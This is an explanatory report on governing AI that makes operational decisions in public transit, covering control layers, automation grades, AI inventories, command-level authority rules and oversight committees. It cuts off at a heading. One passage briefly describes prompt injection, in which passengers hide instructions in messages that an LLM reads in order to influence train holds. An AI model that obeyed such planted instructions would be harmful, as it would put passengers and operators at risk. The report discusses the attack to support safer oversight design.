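# Governance, human override and control requirements for AI that makes operational decisions in public transit

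## How transit systems are controlled and where AI enters

Public transit agencies use two kinds of computer systems to run metros, light rail, commuter rail and buses. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as signals, ventilation and traction power (the electricity that moves trains). Information technology (IT) holds business data, such as timetables, rosters, fares and repair records. Agencies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to both. Most of these AI systems inform or advise staff, but a few make operational decisions. An operational decision is a choice, made by a person or a machine, that changes how trains, buses, power or stations run.

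Governing such a system means settling which decisions it may make, who answers for them, and how staff take back control when it goes wrong. The consequences of an error depend largely on where the AI is used. A bad forecast of when a door motor will wear out costs an agency some money, while a bad command to a track switch could derail a train if there were no safeguards. Railways have many such safeguards, most of them decades older than the AI.

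### One train movement, layer by layer

A metro train at a platform has to cross a junction to reach the next station. The lowest layer of control is the trackside equipment. Track circuits pass a small current through the rails and detect the train because its wheels short the current out. Motors move the switch rails at the junction. The interlocking sits between the sensors and the motors and contains the logic that ties switches and signals together. If another train occupies the route or has it reserved, the interlocking rejects a human controller's request for it. Otherwise, it moves the switches, locks them, and only then clears the signal.

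Once the train moves, automatic train protection (ATP) limits how fast and how far it may go, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds either limit. Either a human driver or automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. ATO handles the throttle, coasting, braking and stopping at the right spot on the platform. Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* compares ATO to the driver's hands and ATP to a safety supervisor who overrides them. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2024) also separates these functions in its requirements for automatic driving. The European Train Control System (ETCS) protects the train, and a separate subsystem drives it.

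Automatic train supervision (ATS) manages trains across the whole line. It compares their positions with the timetable and requests routes from the interlocking. If a train leaves two minutes late, ATS might hold the train ahead of it to even out the gaps, or send another train through a junction first.

Staff in the control centre watch all of this and replan when service can no longer follow the timetable. They turn trains back before the terminus or hold service for the police. They also switch traction power and tunnel fans through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and operating distant equipment. The enterprise network is furthest from the track, and it is where planners write timetables, schedulers assign crews and mechanics log repairs.

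Buses have far fewer layers, with no interlocking or automatic braking by ATP. Dispatchers see vehicles on a map and send instructions, which drivers carry out.

These layers once had little connection with one another. The American Public Transportation Association (APTA), which writes voluntary standards for the industry, described in *Securing Control and Communications Systems in Rail Transit Environments* (2013) how most equipment had moved from direct wiring between pairs of devices to shared digital networks built on ordinary internet protocols. Some transit systems stay in service for more than 30 years, and their designers never expected anyone to connect them to a large network. APTA's *Visibility of Digital Networks, Systems and Assets in Rail Transit Environments* (2026) reports that agencies increasingly connect IT-based analytics to OT, with risks that include devices missing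 from the inventory and unmapped data flows. AI tends to arrive through these same connections, because a model that predicts failures or delays needs data from the equipment below it.

### Vital and non-vital functions

Railway engineers call a function vital if its failure can directly cause a collision, a derailment or similar harm. The clearest example is keeping trains apart, which the interlocking and ATP do. Engineers design vital equipment to fail safe, so that a fault delays trains rather than endangering them. For example, a broken wire in a track circuit cuts off the current just as a train would, so the interlocking treats that stretch of track as occupied and the signal stays red.

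Automatic train operation (ATO) and automatic train supervision (ATS) are normally non-vital, meaning that safety does not depend on them. If ATS sends trains through a junction in a poor order, passengers wait, but the trains do not collide, because the interlocking and automatic train protection (ATP) still check every movement. The same checks apply when an AI component is added to the supervision layer.

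Non-vital systems can still cause harm. APTA sorts rail transit systems into five security zones. Field signalling and interlocking belong to the most critical zone, followed by fire detection and suppression. Traction power SCADA is one step lower, in the "operationally critical" zone. Below it are the enterprise zone, which covers fares, accounting and schedules, and an external zone for the internet, suppliers and business partners. The ranking is sensible for allocating a security budget, but it doesn't reflect how much a command's effect depends on conditions at the time. Cutting traction power to an empty track hurts no one, but cutting it to a train in a smoky tunnel strands the passengers there, and restoring it while a crew is working beside the live rail can kill someone.

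Vital logic also protects better against broken parts than against deception. APTA says the role of cybersecurity is to prevent anyone from tricking fail-safe systems into a wrong decision, and cites a 2007 attack on a Polish tram network that derailed and damaged four vehicles and injured 12 people.

### Grades of automation

The rail industry classifies automatic trains by grade of automation (GoA). The International Electrotechnical Commission defines grades 1 to 4 in its standard 62290-1 (IEC, 2025, third edition). Engineers sometimes add a grade 0 for trams, as in Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine*.

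| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing | The driver drives on sight |
| GoA1 | ATP brakes the train if it speeds or passes a red signal | The driver drives |
| GoA2 | ATO accelerates and brakes, under ATP | A driver in the cab closes the doors and starts the train |
| GoA3 | The system also starts the train and drives it without anyone in the cab | An attendant on board looks after doors and emergencies |
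| GoA4 | The system performs all functions of train operation | Nobody on board needs to run the train; staff intervene from elsewhere |

Unattended metros (GoA4) have been in commercial service for more than 30 years, with examples in Hong Kong and Singapore, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) reports in *Brownfield metro automations* that conversions of older lines are becoming more common.

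Main-line railways are much less automated than metros. Only a few main-line projects have reached GoA2, according to Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. ERA has agreed requirements for GoA1 and GoA2 but includes GoA3 and GoA4 only for information, because automating all the driver's functions needs further work. One of those functions is watching the track for obstacles. Metros in tunnels with platform doors can run without it, but this is harder on railways with level crossings and trespassers, so camera-based obstacle detection is a likely place for learned models to enter driving itself.

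Most "automatic" trains run on fixed rules and don't use the kind of AI that now worries safety engineers, because driverless metros are an old technology. An ATP computer uses a train's speed, the distance left, the gradient and a guaranteed braking rate to calculate whether the train can still stop in time. Engineers wrote that rule and can trace any output back to its inputs, and the same inputs always produce the same output. In a learned model, an algorithm has set thousands or billions of numerical values from past data, and nobody wrote down the resulting rule.

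A train's grade of automation shows how much of the crew's work the system does, but not how it does it. For example, Copenhagen's M3 and M4 metro lines are already driverless, and Cohen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Transit Asset Management*, describes a plan to put AI on their trains to monitor vibration, wheelsets and track condition for maintenance staff. The grades also don't cover dispatching, repairs or power, so an agency needs a separate scale of authority levels, from informing staff to acting alone within limits, for each AI system it owns.

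### The joint guidance and the kinds of AI

The main government guidance on AI in OT is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which appeared on 3 December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The nine agencies organise their advice under four principles:

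1. Understand AI: learn its particular risks, know how developers build it securely, and train staff.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: ask whether the task needs AI at all, protect the data, and question suppliers about the AI inside their products.
3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks: assign responsibilities, test the system, and fold it into existing security work.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices: monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

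(The fourth principle has two wordings. The introduction has "safety and security practices" where the later heading has "oversight and failsafe practices". The content is the same.)

The guidance is voluntary, and CISA and its partners state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. They based it on their expert judgement, without trials comparing one safeguard with another. They also wrote it for critical infrastructure in general, so transit agencies have to adapt it themselves. The named outside contributors are an oil company and five networking and security firms, and the worked example is a maintenance model for an industrial generator. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since published cybersecurity guidance specific to transit, the *Transit Cybersecurity Framework Community Profile* (2026), which belongs with the wider OT security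 programme.

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners defines AI broadly enough to include conventional automation, including the fixed control logic of industrial controllers. But it focuses on three kinds of system that raise harder safety problems.

Predictive machine-learning models find patterns in past data and apply them to new data. For example, a model might learn how a switch motor's current draw changes in the weeks before the motor fails. Large language models (LLMs) generate replies to requests in ordinary language. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. LLMs can also hallucinate, which means they produce plausible but false statements. CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. AI agents are programs that process data, choose an action and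 carry it out, often using an LLM. An agent differs from an adviser mostly in which systems it is connected to. An LLM that drafts a service change for a dispatcher to read becomes part of an agent once someone links it to the software that issues the order.

CISA and its partners show where each kind appears using the Purdue model, a common model that arranges industrial computers by their distance from the physical process. The transit column below gives approximate equivalents because suppliers divide the functions differently.

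| Purdue level | Rough transit equivalent | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Track circuits, switch motors, power breakers, sensors on trains | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Interlocking, on-board ATP and ATO, controllers in substations and fan plants | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a safe state |
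| 2: local supervision | Local control panels, SCADA for a station or substation | Predictive models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | ATS, control-centre systems, stores of operating data | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Scheduling, crew rosters, maintenance records, fares | LLMs and agents for business workflows; analysis of combined IT and OT data |

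Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where the LLMs may work on data exported from the OT network. Some products may not follow this division.

The Purdue level is not a measure of danger. An interlocking and an escalator controller can both sit at level 1, but only the interlocking keeps trains apart. AI at a high level can still affect operations. For example, rostering software at level 4 determines which drivers turn up in the morning, even though it sends no commands to physical equipment.

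### What agencies use now

APTA (2026) surveyed 32 of its member agencies for an AI primer released in May 2026. Customer support and customer analytics were the most common current uses. When planned uses were included, back-office work ranked first (16 agencies, 50%) and operations second (15 agencies, 47%). These two figures are not adoption rates because they include agencies that only plan to use AI, and "operations" includes a good deal of work that never touches a control system. A second survey, for National RTAP's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence and How It Can Be Used in Transit* (2026), covered 24 rural, tribal and other agencies. Both surveys cover only a small part of American transit, and individual deployments are more informative about how much autonomy agencies give their software.

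Much of the AI used in transit only reports problems to staff. In *How SacRT Harnesses AI Technology Daily* (2026), Henry Li, the general manager of Sacramento's transit district, describes two AI-equipped drones that survey tracks and buildings almost daily. They list broken fences, dead lights and overgrown vegetation, which crews then fix. Cameras on a hundred of the district's buses report cars that block bus stops and, more recently, litter and damage at the stops. New York has piloted AI to detect people on the tracks, where response time matters far more and the role of staff needs closer attention.

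Maintenance forecasting goes a little further, because the forecast can determine where a crew goes next. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority uses it on buses, and the reported gains show how uncertain figures in this field can be. APTA credits the system with a 75% increase in maintenance productivity, while Cohen gives 43%, from material on an award to the agency's supplier, Preteckt. Both report a 24% cut in material costs. A large gain is possible, but an agency should find out how either productivity figure was measured before building a business case on it. Cohen finds that AI in asset management generally has mostly been used for prediction, anomaly detection and decision support, with little fully autonomous decision-making.

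AI is also being developed to support control-centre staff, which brings it closer to operational decisions. Google is providing $2.1 million for the Public Transit Intelligence Hub, a three-year project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Transit Lab. According to Mass Transit's *MIT Transit Lab to develop AI hub for public transportation agencies*, the hub will combine predictive models, optimisation software and an LLM in one display for control-centre staff, who will make the decisions. Awad Abdelhalim, the project's technical lead, says the goal is not to automate those decisions. One reason for caution, he says, is that most real operating problems in transit involve several interested parties and have no single correct answer against which to score a model.

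Commercial scheduling agents do more of the work themselves. Optibus, a supplier of transit planning software, launched one in June 2026. Haynes (2026), in *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations*, reports from the company's announcement that the agent generates schedules that take account of labour agreements, finds qualified drivers for open shifts and suggests responses to disruption. Goldstein (2026), writing for Optibus in *Optibus Agent Webinar*, adds that the agent executes tasks inside the platform and that the user reviews them before it applies anything. These are the supplier's claims about its own product. The value of the review will depend on whether schedulers read every change when the agent proposes many at once.

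Prairie Hills Transit, a small rural operator, uses the most autonomous software in this group. It serves 15 communities in western South Dakota with 55 vehicles, and much of its work is paratransit (booked rides for people who cannot easily use ordinary services). It began using an AI dispatch system from the supplier QRyde on 25 April 2022. Johnson (2024) reports in *Providing a Dynamic, Data-Driven Micro-Transit Service with Smart Dispatch Using Artificial Intelligence* that when a trip is running late, the dispatcher can move it to another driver, ask the software for the best placement, or leave the software running continuously to resolve late trips by itself. In automatic mode, the software also assigns same-day bookings and notifies passengers of delays, with minimal human intervention. The dispatcher's choice of mode therefore determines whether the software gives advice or acts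 independently.

Prairie Hills provided 111,630 trips in 2022, up from 101,953 the year before, while late pick-ups fell from 11,814 to 11,715, or from 11.6% to 10.5% of trips. This improvement is modest and hard to attribute to the AI, because the system went live nearly a third of the way through 2022 and the comparison has no control group. A QRyde director co-wrote the report, and its acknowledgements credit the supplier's team with the "independent evaluation". Johnson doesn't say how many decisions the software made alone or how many were bad. The physical risk is low because every bus has a driver, but a wrong assignment can still make someone miss a medical appointment, and the project was meant to serve medical trips.

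### Wrong with nothing broken

In conventional safety engineering, engineers assume that parts will fail. They can list the parts, estimate how often each one fails, and design the system so that every failure they can foresee leaves it in a safe state. For example, if a wire breaks or a relay drops out, the signal turns red.

A learned model can be wrong without any of that happening. Suppose an agency trains a model to predict switch-motor failures from the current the motors draw, and later fits a new type of motor on one line. The sensors, network and software all work as designed, but the predictions for that line are poor because the model learned from the old motors. Engineers call this kind of gradual loss of accuracy drift, and CISA and its partners list changes to the physical process among its causes. Cohen warns that performance may "silently degrade" when an agency buys AI as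 a one-time deliverable without requiring the supplier to monitor and retrain it. A model can also err on its first day, when it encounters an event unlike anything in its training data.

Fail-safe design offers little help here because it responds only to faults. A bad recommendation can also be hard to tell from a good one in a control room, since two experienced dispatchers may disagree about the right response to the same disruption. The agency has to catch the error in the output itself or limit in advance what a wrong output can do.

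## Inventory and limits on what each AI system may decide

An agency needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can limit what each one may decide. CISA and its partners recommend listing every AI component in an operational technology (OT) system, along with any other component that relies on it.

Even a city surrounded by technology companies can lack such a list. In 2024, San Francisco's legislators found that the city's technology department did not generally know which AI products other departments were using. Their remedy was an amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). It requires departments to answer 22 questions about each AI technology they have bought, borrowed or received as a gift, including its purpose, training data, accuracy and level of human oversight. The city expects suppliers to provide most of the answers. In February 2026,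 more than a year after the law passed, the catalogue entry for the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) still called the list preliminary and possibly incomplete. (The description may have lagged behind the data, which the city had changed a few days earlier.)

San Francisco's questions are better suited to a public register than to a control centre, because they don't cover which commands the AI can send, which equipment receives those commands, or who can switch the AI off.

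### What to record

A transit agency needs at least seven facts about each AI system. The example is a hypothetical camera system that can stop a train when someone is on the track.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detects people on the track beside platform 2 |
| Supplier | The camera maker, and the separate firm that trained the model |
| Data in | Live video from eight cameras; train positions from ATS |
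| Commands out | A request to stop; no command to release the train |
| Equipment reached | The brakes of approaching trains, through the signalling system |
| Who can switch it off | The line controller, from the control-centre console |
| What depends on it | Automatic platform announcements; a decision to staff the platform only at peak times |

Commands and equipment need the closest checking. A supplier may sell a product as advisory even though its software account can change settings, so engineers should check its actual permissions and connections. An agency's dependence on a system is easy to overlook because much of it is organisational. If managers moved staff off a platform because cameras now monitor it, switching off the cameras leaves the platform less safe than it was before the agency bought them.

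The entry should also show whether the model keeps learning after installation, because a system that changes its own behaviour can depart from its specification and is difficult to validate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its example classification allows learning in service only for AI that has no effect on a safety function.

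An AI inventory is more useful if it covers only learned models, LLMs and agents, and leaves the rest to the ordinary OT asset inventory. An agency that took the joint guidance's broad definition of AI literally would list every industrial controller it owns. The inventory should also cover security software that uses AI. San Francisco exempts AI used solely for internal cybersecurity if it makes no decisions affecting the public's rights or safety, but a tool that automatically isolates a suspicious computer could cut a controller off from traction power SCADA.

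### AI inside suppliers' products

An agency can easily find AI that it bought as AI, because there is a business case and a contract for it. AI also arrives inside other products. A new SCADA release may include a learned alarm filter, or a replacement camera may come with object detection, and the purchase order will list only the software or the camera. CISA and its partners report that suppliers increasingly build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work.

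Echols (2025), in *The Hidden Risk*, advises transit agencies to look for AI in supplier platforms, control logic and asset-management tools. These are sensible places to search, although Echols runs a cybersecurity company, recommends a self-designed governance framework, and gives no figures for how common hidden AI is.

Suppliers' paperwork only partly helps with the inventory. CISA and its partners suggest requesting a software bill of materials, a list of a product's software components. The minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so a bill that meets the minimum may name a machine-learning library without showing what the model does or who trained it. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, mention AI bills of materials as a way to make an AI tool's recommendations traceable. But their document is only a concept note for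 future NIST guidance and doesn't specify what such a bill should contain.

The agency therefore also has to look for AI functions itself. It can ask each supplier in writing which functions use a learned model and where that model runs. It can also check release notes for new "smart" features and ask suppliers about unexplained traffic from their OT devices to outside addresses. Dispatchers and technicians can often identify screens that have started showing recommendations.

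The search for AI also needs to cover engineering tools. The ISO/IEC report, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, has separate categories for AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. For example, a tool that drafts data tables for an interlocking may never connect to the railway, but an error in its output could reach vital equipment if later checks miss it.

### Five authority levels

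Once the agency knows what it has, it can fix how much each system may decide. Five authority levels cover most transit uses:

1. Inform: the system reports a condition or a forecast, and staff decide what to do about it.
2. Recommend: the system proposes a specific action, which staff carry out themselves if they agree.
3. Act after approval: the system prepares a command and sends it only when a person agrees.
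4. Act unless vetoed: the system announces a command, waits for a set time, and sends it if nobody objects.
5. Act alone within limits: the system sends commands immediately, inside fixed bounds, while staff watch and can step in.

The biggest technical change comes when a tool goes from only recommending actions to carrying them out after approval, because it then needs a connection for sending commands. With that connection in place, a software fault or an intruder could send a command that nobody approved.

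Scales like this date back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles and gave rise to a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed that scale further in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the bottom of the scale the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human. In the middle, the computer suggests one option, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or allows a limited time for a veto. These steps correspond to "recommend", "act after approval" and "act unless vetoed". The highest levels differ mainly in whether the computer tells anyone what it did. A transit agency has no good reason to let the computer act without reporting it, so "act alone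 within limits" replaces all of these levels.

Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished four kinds of work a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system may be highly automated in one kind of work but not another. For example, cameras can collect and analyse video without help while a person decides whether to stop a train.

AI developers now have their own autonomy scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The word "approver" could mislead a buyer, because a supplier's "approver" mode may allow far more than "act after approval" does. At that level the agent works unprompted and turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for particular actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification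 Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort an organisation's own agents by risk, and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises.

CISA and its partners use a simpler division between passive and active AI. Passive AI gives recommendations, which staff can handle through their existing process for approving changes. Active AI directly influences control. The guidance urges caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. This division is a good starting point, but it groups systems that wait for approval with systems that act alone.

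### A rule for assigning the level

An authority level should apply to a command rather than a whole product. An agency might safely let software trim the power supply to a quiet line but not let it re-energise a track where people may be working. For each command, four steps give the highest level the agency should allow:

1. Worst credible harm: work out what a wrong or badly timed command could do if no member of staff caught it. Count a missed command as well if the agency has cut back another safeguard because it relies on the AI.
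2. Independent safety limit: leave out any harm that a conventional, separately verified control would prevent whatever the AI asked for. If death or serious injury is still credible, the ceiling is "act after approval". Otherwise it is "act alone within limits".
3. Reversibility: if staff could not undo the action before it did its damage, lower the ceiling by one level.
4. Time to intervene: if the resulting level relies on a person to catch a mistake, compare the time that person needs with the time available. If there isn't enough, the AI may only inform, and conventional equipment or a fixed procedure has to make the urgent decision.

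This rule doesn't count staff vigilance as a safety limit. The ISO/IEC report warns that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even add to it. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a driver who doesn't know about black ice can't see why an automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

Much of the four-step rule comes from military practice. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), the US Defense Department's system safety standard, sorts software into five control categories based on how much authority it has over hazardous equipment, whether there is time to intervene, and whether independent mechanisms can contain a failure. Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the hazard to decide how thoroughly to analyse and test the software. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions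 in Safety-Critical Systems*, likewise say that software with more autonomy over hazardous functions takes more effort to assure. The four-step rule uses similar factors, plus reversibility, to limit how much authority the software may have.

Here is the rule applied to ten commands from five hypothetical systems:

| System and command | Worst credible harm | Time for staff to check | Can staff undo it in time? | Independent safety limit | Highest level |
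|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance predictor: add an inspection | Wasted labour | Days | Yes | Not needed | Act alone within limits |
| Maintenance predictor: postpone an inspection | Derailment from a missed defect | Days or weeks | Yes | None | Act after approval |
| Dispatch adviser: reroute a train | Train sent towards a fire | Minutes | Not always | Interlocking and ATP, against collisions and derailments only | Recommend |
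| Bus assignment: ordinary trip | Late passenger | Minutes to hours | Yes, before pick-up | Not needed | Act alone within limits |
| Bus assignment: trip to dialysis | Missed treatment | Hours | Yes, before pick-up | None | Act after approval |
| Platform-edge detection: stop a train | Minor falls on board; delay | Seconds | Yes | The train's own controls cap the braking rate | Act alone within limits |
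| Platform-edge detection: release a train | Death of a person on the track | Minutes, with the train stopped | No | None | Recommend |
| Traction-power control: trim the load | Slower trains | Minutes | Yes | Conventional controller holds a minimum voltage | Act alone within limits |
| Traction-power control: cut the power | Passengers stranded in smoke | Minutes | Usually | None for this hazard | Act after approval |
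| Traction-power control: restore the power | Electrocution of a track worker | Minutes, with the power off | No | None | Recommend |

The platform-edge system gets the most authority because a person would often be too slow to stop the train, and a false alarm at a platform usually causes only a short delay. This authority depends on the agency keeping its existing safeguards, such as drivers who watch the track. The ISO/IEC report makes a similar allowance for AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. If the agency withdrew the other safeguards, a missed detection could lead to a death, with no other safeguard to prevent it. The stop command would no longer qualify for this allowance, and the agency would have to restore the safeguards or prove the AI as a safety system in its own right.

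In maintenance, false alarms and missed failures both matter. The joint guidance gives the example of a model for generators that should detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk CISA and its partners list for a bad prediction is that staff replace equipment too early. A model can also miss a failure, which is the more dangerous error if the agency has lengthened its inspection intervals because of the forecasts.

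An agency can sometimes give an AI system more autonomy by restricting the commands it can issue. A dispatch tool that can reroute any train should only make recommendations. If the tool can only hold a train at a platform for up to 60 seconds, with a conventional timer enforcing the limit and a fire-alarm signal canceling the hold, it could act without human approval because the remaining harm is a short delay.

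Nobody has tested this rule on an operating transit system, and setting the threshold at serious injury is a judgement. Examples from a standards body would help agencies check their own answers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain some, but it was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### Language models and safety decisions

LLMs need a stricter limit than the rule alone would set. CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs to make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because hallucinations would give operators false information. They say the possible results include unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production.

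The advice is sound, but LLMs are improving quickly, so the argument that they often make mistakes may not last. A stronger argument is that a low average error rate is little evidence of how a model will perform in the rare situations where a safety decision matters, such as smoke in a tunnel during a power failure, and engineers would need evidence for those situations in particular. The ISO/IEC report sorts AI technology by whether engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably either need methods beyond the existing safety standards or fall into a class for which no adequate methods were known in 2024, when the report was published. LLMs are very large deep-learning models that accept almost any text as input, which makes them especially hard to test. Removing the randomness from their replies wouldn't solve this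 problem, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Making an LLM more accurate on ordinary questions doesn't prevent people from manipulating it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an LLM will read. If an LLM could read passengers' messages and also hold trains, any passenger might be able to influence the service. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the cybersecurity risks of AI, but they don't use it in their argument about safety decisions, although it would have supported that argument.

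It is also hard to say what counts as making a safety decision. An LLM that summarises 200 alarms for a controller makes no decision itself, but if it leaves out a fire alarm, the controller may make the wrong one. The guidance's point about false information applies here too. Banning safety staff from using LLMs would go too far, because it would rule out useful tools such as a rulebook search that shows the original text beside the answer.

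A workable policy would let an LLM inform or recommend on safety matters only when a person has the time and means to check its output against the source. The LLM should have no connection for sending commands that could cause serious injury even with the independent safety limits in place. This is one level stricter than the general rule, which would sometimes allow action after approval. The general rule is enough for tasks where a mistake would waste only time or money, such as filling an open shift.

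### When the assigned level no longer fits

A tool's assigned level can differ from how it is used in the control centre. Staff may come to over-rely on its advice, and a tool that they always obey is in effect acting alone. The military standard addresses part of this problem. As Smith explains, software that displays safety information requiring an immediate, predetermined response from an operator counts as semi-autonomous, the second-highest category of control. This category also includes software that directly commands hazardous equipment with independent safeguards available to intervene. An alert that requires a dispatcher to stop a train immediately therefore belongs in this category, even if the supplier calls it advisory.

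*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem. An agency can look for such approvals in its records by checking how quickly staff accepted recommendations that turned out to be wrong. If staff accepted those as quickly as the rest, the agency should reclassify the tool as acting alone and apply the rule again. The acceptance rate alone is a poor guide, because dispatchers who accept 98% of recommendations may be getting good advice.

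An update can raise a system's authority without anyone at the agency deciding to. Suppose a scheduling product has always shown its proposals to a planner, and a new release applies them automatically by default. The inventory will still list the product under "recommend". CISA and its partners advise that operators should control when AI features are enabled or disabled. New features should therefore stay off until someone has assigned them a level, and a retrained model needs to be checked again even if its menus look the same. Some products can also change level without an update. Dispatchers at Prairie Hills Transit can switch their software from advising on late trips to resolving them by itself, so an inventory should record the highest level that staff can select.

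Classifying systems one at a time also misses what they do together. Echols warns that AI systems which nobody designed to coordinate can act against each other, or against emergency protocols, during an incident. Echols gives no real case, so the example here is hypothetical. A maintenance model only informs, by marking a bus as likely to fail. The assignment software reads that mark, withdraws the bus and cancels its trips without human approval. The maintenance model can now, in effect, cancel trips, although its entry in the inventory hasn't changed. It should have the same level as any system that acts on its output before a person sees it.

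AI can also increase the demand on a safety system without being part of it. If a dispatch tool makes up for delays by running trains closer together, ATP may have to brake them more often. The ISO/IEC report has a separate category for such indirect effects. Smith advises engineers to reassess the control category of older software when it becomes part of a larger combination of systems. A transit agency can do the same whenever it connects two tools, by tracing each output until it reaches a person or equipment.

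## Governance bodies, accountability and supplier contracts

Someone has to approve each AI system's authority level, someone has to be able to stop the system at any hour, and someone has to answer for the results. One person or committee can rarely do all three. A committee that meets monthly can approve a system but can't stop it in the middle of the night, and the dispatcher who stops it shouldn't have to answer for the decision to buy it.

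### The proposed steering committee and existing safety roles

In May 2025, Echols proposed that transit agencies set up an "OT AI Steering Committee" with members from cybersecurity, engineering, operations and legal. Before an agency deployed any AI, the committee would decide how to evaluate and monitor it and how to assign accountability for it. Echols imagines software that saves electricity by reducing the supply to quiet parts of a rail network. During a disruption, it restores power too slowly and strands passengers because nobody had noticed its behaviour drifting. The committee's operations staff might have asked beforehand what the software would do on an abnormal day. But Echols names no agency that has tried such a committee. Echols also sells a maturity framework for this purpose, AiM FRAME, and recommends it in the article alongside NIST's free AI Risk Management Framework.

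CISA and its partners suggest a somewhat different group, made up of senior leaders (including the chief executive and the chief information security officer, or CISO), experts in OT, IT and AI, the cybersecurity team, and any suppliers the agency needs for oversight. Including the chief executive matters because a committee of middle managers may be unable to refuse a project that a powerful department wants.

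Neither proposal names the safety department. This is a serious gap in the United States, where federal rules already define safety roles within transit agencies. The accountable executive, usually the general manager or chief executive, answers for the agency's safety plan and controls the staff and money needed to carry it out. The chief safety officer runs the safety programme and reports directly to the accountable executive. Larger agencies also have a safety committee, with equal numbers of front-line and management representatives, which approves the safety plan and recommends ways to reduce risks.

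| Who takes part | Echols's committee | Joint guidance | Existing US safety roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Not named | Yes | Yes, usually as accountable executive |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | No set role |
| Engineering and operations | Yes | Yes, as OT experts | Often, as management members of the safety committee |
| Lawyers | Yes | Not named | No set role |
| Safety department | Not named | Not named | Yes, through the chief safety officer |
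| Front-line staff | Not named | In regular review sessions | Yes, half of the safety committee |
| Suppliers | Not named | Yes, where needed | No set role |

The federal rule allows an agency to have a separate safety plan for each mode. Metro Transit's *Bus Transportation Agency Safety Plan* (2026), for example, covers only buses in the Minneapolis area. An agency with separate plans should check that an AI tool shared by bus and rail controllers appears in both plans.

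### A new committee or the safety committee

The main argument for using the safety committee is that an AI hazard is a safety hazard like any other. If a dispatch tool could send a train towards a fire, that risk belongs in the same hazard log as worn brakes, and the same executive should answer for both. The committee's front-line members are also most likely to know how colleagues will use a tool at the end of a long shift. A separate AI committee might approve the tool without hearing from them.

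On the other hand, the safety committee may have nobody who can question a supplier about training data or network access. It already has to discuss injuries, assaults and near misses, so it could have little time left for AI. Some AI problems also fall outside its remit. Jalali's *Strategic AI Policies* describes a paratransit scheduling agent that produces efficient routes but ignores riders' disability accommodations, because that data is in another system. The schedule may be safe and still break disability law. A committee that included a lawyer would be more likely to catch this.

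Government departments have also had to choose between creating an AI board and using an existing body. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT, 2024) made its existing council for new transport technologies its AI governance board, and the council oversees specialist working groups. The UK Government's AI playbook offers two options, an AI board or AI representation on an existing board.

A transit agency may also have a third body that could help, a change control board. *Evolving Role of the Transit CISO* (Khan, 2025), written by the CISO of New Jersey's statewide operator, NJ TRANSIT, recommends a board with members from IT, operations, engineering and cybersecurity. It would review new systems that cross the boundary between IT and OT, software updates to safety-critical systems, and emergency changes that skipped the normal process. The board would therefore review an AI tool connected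 to train control, although Khan doesn't propose it as an AI committee.

Most agencies would probably do best to leave approval with the accountable executive, advised by the safety committee, and have the change control board do the technical review. A separate AI committee makes more sense at a large agency with dozens of systems, if the chief safety officer and a front-line representative sit on it. These recommendations are judgements, because nobody has compared the arrangements in practice. The Transportation Research Board's *Measuring and Mitigating Risk in Transit Automation Testing and Implementation* describes a $75,000 project, due to finish in April 2027, to document how agencies evaluate these risks. According to the project description, no existing research guides agencies from procurement through ongoing management.

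### Decision rights for one system

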